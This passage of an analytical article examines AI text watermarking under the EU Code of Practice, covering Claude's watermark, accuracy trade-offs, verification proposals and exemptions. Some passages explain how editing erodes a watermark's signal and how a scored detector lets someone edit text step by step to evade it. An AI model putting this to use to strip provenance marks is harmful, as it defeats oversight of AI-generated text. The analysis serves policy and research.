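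Users remain free to reword a chatbot's text under the European Commission's Code, because its prohibition on removal covers only metadata, such as the signed label attached to a file. Gruber infers that they may no longer do so from a summary of the Code by the analyst Ben Thompson, also quoted in the post, who wrote that providers must forbid users to remove the watermark.

Some people still object in principle to a third party's interests having any influence on their text, and no measurement of quality can refute that objection. Anthropic's post also omits a practical drawback. Answers generated with the same key vary less, so a user who asks Claude the same question ten times may see more agreement than the model's knowledge justifies.

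### The replies

Readers who took Goedecke's quiz did hardly better than chance at spotting watermarked answers, which is good evidence against the claim that the watermark visibly spoils the prose. The quiz can't show whether watermarked answers contain more errors.

*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an article by the news outlet Euractiv in which two of the experts who led the drafting of the Code's provider section also defended watermarking. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, said that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agreed.

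The experiments do not support such a general claim. Length mainly affects how well a watermark can be detected, while harm to accuracy depends on how the watermark changes the token probabilities. A distribution-preserving watermark should cause no loss on average at any length, but a strong green list damaged medical explanations several hundred words long. Short texts suffered most in WaterBench because their watermarks needed extreme settings to be detectable. The 200-token threshold removes the need for such settings but does not stop a provider from using a distortionary watermark on longer text.

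### Why neither side can prove its case

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is verification. The experiments on open models test SynthID-Text as a method, but the dispute is about Claude. Critics apply results from green-list watermarks to Claude, and Anthropic relies on Google's results for Gemini, but neither set of results shows how the watermark affects Claude.

The disputed claims about Claude's watermark differ in the evidence needed to settle them. Anyone can check whether Claude's text contains hidden characters, and inspections so far have found none, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement. Testing whether the watermark lowers Claude's quality would require answers from the same model with the watermark on and off, which only Anthropic can supply. The claim that the watermark identifies individual users is even harder to check. A company could give each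 customer a separate key and trace a text by finding the key that fits. The text would look the same as if everyone shared one key, so only an audit of the company's systems could rule this out.

Nemecek and colleagues propose five requirements:

1. Providers should release matched outputs and a detector that reports a score, together with the thresholds that turn a score into a verdict.
2. They should disclose the watermark's configuration and strength, any entropy cutoff, and the share of each type of content that falls below it.
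3. Accredited auditors should examine how providers manage keys and calibrate detectors, and people should have an independent way to dispute a result.
4. Researchers and regulators should agree on one evaluation protocol, with separate results for different languages and types of content.
5. Providers should offer a common interface for submitting text to each company's detector.

A company could meet the first two requirements on its own, but the others need institutions that do not yet exist. The Code does, however, require signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2027.

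The second requirement would do the most to settle the accuracy question with the least effort. If Anthropic confirmed that it uses two candidates per match, applies the watermark after all filtering and keeps a full record of used contexts, the averaging argument would apply to each answer. Nemecek and colleagues note that disclosing these settings would not reveal anything about the key. Matched outputs would still be needed to catch software errors, and outsiders would have to choose the prompts, since a company could otherwise publish a flattering sample.

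The scored detector is more debatable, because anyone who can see its scores could edit a text a little at a time and keep the changes that lowered them. Limiting the detector to accredited researchers would reduce this risk but would leave the public dependent on a small group of testers.

Outsiders can also learn more than the argument suggests by sending Claude the same prompt many times and measuring how much the answers vary, which is how users have identified watermarks before. Researchers could also test the six older models with unreliable watermarks. If the watermark disappears when the temperature moves off its default, they could compare answers at the default with answers at a temperature 0.01 lower, which would barely change the probabilities. This would come close to a matched comparison, but finding no difference would prove little unless the researchers knew that the watermark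 had been off at the lower temperature.

The European Commission excludes source code from the duty of detectability, along with comments that form an integral part of it. A provider whose watermark is undetectable in code is therefore not breaking the rules as the Commission reads them. Nemecek and colleagues appear to be mistaken when they write that code falls under the same duty as other text. They also write that outsiders can't tell whether providers meet the duty.

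### Does the duty push providers towards harmful settings?

A distribution-preserving watermark is hard to detect in text that leaves the model little choice, as the tests on open models showed. If a regulator required a 95% detection rate, then at a 1% false-alarm rate the average marked text would have to score about 4 standard deviations above unmarked text. Nemecek and colleagues measured a detection rate of 56–59% on 400-token prose, which corresponds to about 2.5 standard deviations. Since the score grows at best with the square root of the length, a text would need at least 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. A trained detector would need somewhat less text.

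Editing makes the task harder. *Watermarking* gives a formula for a scheme that computes each seed from the previous h tokens. If an editor replaces a random share d of the tokens, a token keeps its signal only when neither it nor any of the h tokens before it has changed. The share of the signal that survives is

(1 − d)^(h + 1).

If the watermark uses the four previous tokens to choose each new one, replacing one word in ten leaves 59% of the signal. The evidence grows with the square root of the text's length, so the edited text would have to be 2.9 times as long to give the same result as before. The Code's robustness tests include word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation, all of which can do more damage than replacing one word in ten.

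A provider can improve detection to some extent without lowering average accuracy by adding tournament layers or training a better detector. After that, the easiest step is to add a third candidate to each match. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, this raises the first layer's signal by about half, which would more than halve the length of text needed for detection. But the third candidate also distorts the probabilities. In the medical tests, explanations got sharply worse once SynthID-Text passed roughly 90% detection.

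The present rules put little pressure on providers to take that step. They set no minimum detection rate, allow weak results on text just over 200 tokens, and let each company choose its own benchmarks. A provider that limits its detector to experts is also unlikely to face public complaints about missed texts, but it has already seen how quickly users complain about quality, so for now it has a commercial reason to prefer a weak watermark.

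That could change when regulators adopt shared benchmarks. A benchmark that ranked companies only by detection and resistance to editing would favor watermarks that distort the text more. Providers must also follow the state of the art as it advances, so a competitor's stronger but less accurate watermark might become the standard for good practice. A company could answer that the Act allows for costs and for the limits of each type of content, and that a loss of accuracy is one or the other. But the European Commission does not mention accuracy when it explains those terms, and no court has ruled on them.

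Adding accuracy to the benchmark would remove most of this danger. Regulators could ask each provider to report the detection rate, along with the model's scores on factual questions and calculations with the watermark on and off. They could also accept a low detection rate on factual text as the limit of what is technically feasible. Nothing in the Act prevents either approach.

### Reasoning, code and medical text

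The rules already let providers exempt source code and a model's hidden reasoning, two types of text for which researchers have measured harm from watermarking. In its discussion of AI agents, the Commission describes chains of thought as intermediate steps that need no mark. More generally, the duty does not cover content that people are not meant to perceive. The rules are less clear about reasoning that a chatbot displays, because users can read it like any other text.

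A provider that used a green list could therefore leave the reasoning trace unmarked. Doing so kept accuracy close to normal in the tests on medical exam questions. Anthropic has not said whether it marks Claude's hidden reasoning.

Medical text has no specific exemption. A chatbot's long answer about a drug and a summary of a patient's history written for the patient must both carry a watermark. The translation exception covers a hospital leaflet translated with AI, and short replies fall below the Code's threshold.

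An exemption for business use might cover some internal hospital notes. The text must be strictly technical, seen only by a limited group of professionals within the organisations concerned, and not intended for sharing outside them. The Commission gives internal documentation as an example but does not discuss clinical notes, many of which leave the hospital with the patient.

For everything else, a provider can reduce the risk by leaving drug names, doses and laboratory values unmarked and watermarking only the surrounding prose. The watermark would then be harder to detect, particularly in a short text full of figures. The provider could argue that the phrase "technically feasible" permits this, but regulators have yet to say whether they agree.
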